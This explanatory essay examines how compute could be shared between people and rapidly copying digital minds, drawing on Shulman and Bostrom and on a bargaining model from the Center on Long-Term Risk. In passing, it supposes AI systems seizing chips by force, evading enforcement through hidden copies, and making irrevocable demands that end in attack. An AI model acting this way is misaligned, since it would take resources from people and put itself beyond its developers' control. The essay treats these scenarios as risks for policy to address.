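A digital mind can produce a fully trained copy of itself as soon as it has hardware to run the copy on, whereas a child takes years to raise. As long as a copy earns more than its hardware costs, someone has a reason to make another. The copies then compete for work until each earns just enough to keep running, which may be far less than a person needs to buy food.

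Suppose a government tries to be fair by giving every person and every digital mind an equal share of compute. There are 8 billion people and 8 billion chips, which is about 500 times the number of chips running at the end of 2025. There are 8 million digital minds at first, their number doubles every year, and each needs at least a tenth of a chip.

| Year | Digital minds | Chips per head | People's share of all chips |
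|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 million | 1.00 | 99.9% |
| 5 | 256 million | 0.97 | 97% |
| 10 | 8.2 billion | 0.49 | 49% |
| 13 | 65.5 billion | 0.11 | 11% |

For the first five years, people would hardly notice their shares shrinking. In the fourteenth year, the number of minds would reach 72 billion and copying would stop, because everyone's share would have fallen to the tenth of a chip that a digital mind needs. A person who rented out that share at $3 per chip-hour would earn about $2,600 a year. If the rent fell to 10 cents, roughly the cost of the electricity, the person would earn less than $90 a year before paying for electricity.

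Building more chip factories would only postpone the decline in each share of computing power. If the stock of chips grew by 50 per cent a year, each share would increase until digital minds outnumbered people, then start to shrink, eventually by a quarter each year.

Equal shares per copy also penalise AI systems that limit their own copying. Suppose two systems start with a million copies each, and one doubles every year while the other quadruples. After five years the slower one has 32 million copies and the faster one just over a billion, so the slower one receives 3 per cent of their combined share.

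Allocating compute by need instead would favour digital minds even more. In one of Shulman and Bostrom's examples, the energy that sustains one person for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, supporting 120 times as much life.

A discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that the paper seems to confuse two ideas. The first is that a single digital mind could get more well-being from a given resource than any human. The second is that digital minds together could outweigh people because there are so many of them. The copying problem depends only on the second idea, and in the table no digital mind has a stronger claim than any person.

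### Rules for dividing compute

One proposal is to limit the copying of AI systems. Shulman and Bostrom suggest requiring permits, or a deposit large enough to support each new mind. They argue that people would accept similar rules for themselves if anyone could produce a baby every few minutes. The main objection is that such limits restrict a freedom to reproduce that most people regard as a basic right. The limits would also be hard to enforce without chip tracking, since a hidden data centre could hold millions of unregistered copies. A system that can't make copies may still ask for more chips to run faster or become a larger mind.

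Another proposal is to fix the shares of people and digital minds in advance, whatever their numbers. If people in the example were guaranteed half of the chips, each would keep half a chip even if there were a trillion digital minds, and new copies would reduce only the shares of other copies. Shulman and Bostrom consider giving digital minds 99.99 per cent of resources and people 0.01 per cent. Someone who cares only about total well-being would find this almost as good as giving digital minds everything. People might find it at least 90 per cent as good as having everything themselves, because digital minds would make the world so rich.

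If people kept 0.01 per cent of computing power, the amount they received would depend on when the split took effect. At the end of 2025, 0.01 per cent of the world's running AI chips was at most 1,600 H100-equivalents, or one for every 5 million people. The total would have to grow 10,000-fold before people's share matched all the compute in use at the end of 2025. The main objection is that nobody may be able to enforce the agreement once digital minds are far stronger than people. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating digital minds so that a large majority want to uphold it. They also ask whether it is wrong to design someone's preferences so that they will agree. Many people would be alarmed if parents did this to a child, but a programmer has to give a new mind some preferences.

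A third possibility is to give each person an endowment of property before digital minds become numerous, and let newcomers live on what they earn or what their creators give them. Anyone who copies a digital mind then has to pay for the copy. Chips themselves would make a poor endowment, because newer chips soon make up most of the total supply. Shares in the companies that make and own chips would be better, though some people would sell or lose their shares.

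The moral objection to an endowment is that it favours whoever came first. If a digital mind has the same experiences and abilities as a person, it is hard to explain why it should start with nothing. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether such a preference for humans would resemble racial supremacy. They still think protecting people's property could be a reasonable compromise, much as societies pay to protect minorities whose care is expensive.

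### Do AI systems have interests at all?

Shulman and Bostrom assume that a suitably designed AI could be conscious. If that is wrong, and only conscious beings have interests, AI systems have no moral claim to compute. Giving each person and each AI system an equal share would then take chips from people and give them to systems that have no interests. A company could also run a billion copies of a program and collect their shares.

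Having preferences may be enough to give an AI system a claim to a share of computing power, and a system can act on preferences whether or not it is conscious. But a thermostat can also act on preferences in a very simple way, and Shulman and Bostrom point out that giving every set of preferences equal weight would give a thermostat's as much weight as those of a far more complex mind. Someone has to decide which systems have claims, and the companies that own AI systems would profit more from some decisions than others.

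People might still offer compute to an AI system without interests if it could otherwise seize chips by force. That threat would be a reason to make a deal, as in the proposal to compensate AI systems with compute, but it would not show that the AI deserved the compute. Shulman and Bostrom observe that dividing resources by bargaining power comes close to "might makes right". Such a division would also give nothing to a digital mind that could suffer but could not fight.

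### Bargaining over shares

Bargaining may determine how computing power is shared, whether or not anyone thinks the result is fair. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict involving AI, published *A high-level model of AI bargaining* in June 2026. The paper lists the "allocation of compute among stakeholders" among the things that AI systems might bargain over. The two parties in its model, Alice and Bob, are both AI systems.

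Before Alice and Bob bargain over chips, each can bind itself to a rule for what it will demand and prove to the other that it has done so. If Alice binds herself to demand half of the chips and Bob binds himself to demand 70 per cent, their demands total 120 per cent and no deal is possible. Each then takes whatever action it chose for that case, which may be an attack.

In Fearon's account of war, deals fail because the parties hide their strength or can't make binding promises. Neither problem exists in the Center on Long-Term Risk's model, because nobody has private information and every commitment is credible. The parties may still fight, because each can gain by committing first to a high demand, and both may do so before learning of the other's commitment. One party might even cut off communication to show the other that committing early won't influence it, but the other can do the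 same.

Conditional commitments could help. For example, Alice could bind herself to demand 50 per cent but reopen the question if Bob's demand was incompatible with hers. Each side would need to be able to check the other's rule, perhaps by examining its software.

The model does not predict how AI systems would divide compute. It leaves out reputation, has only two parties and doesn't represent the choices of human developers. Developers may have the most influence before bargaining begins, because they can decide which commitments a system may make. Without such limits, an AI system negotiating for chips on a company's behalf could make a demand that it could no longer withdraw.
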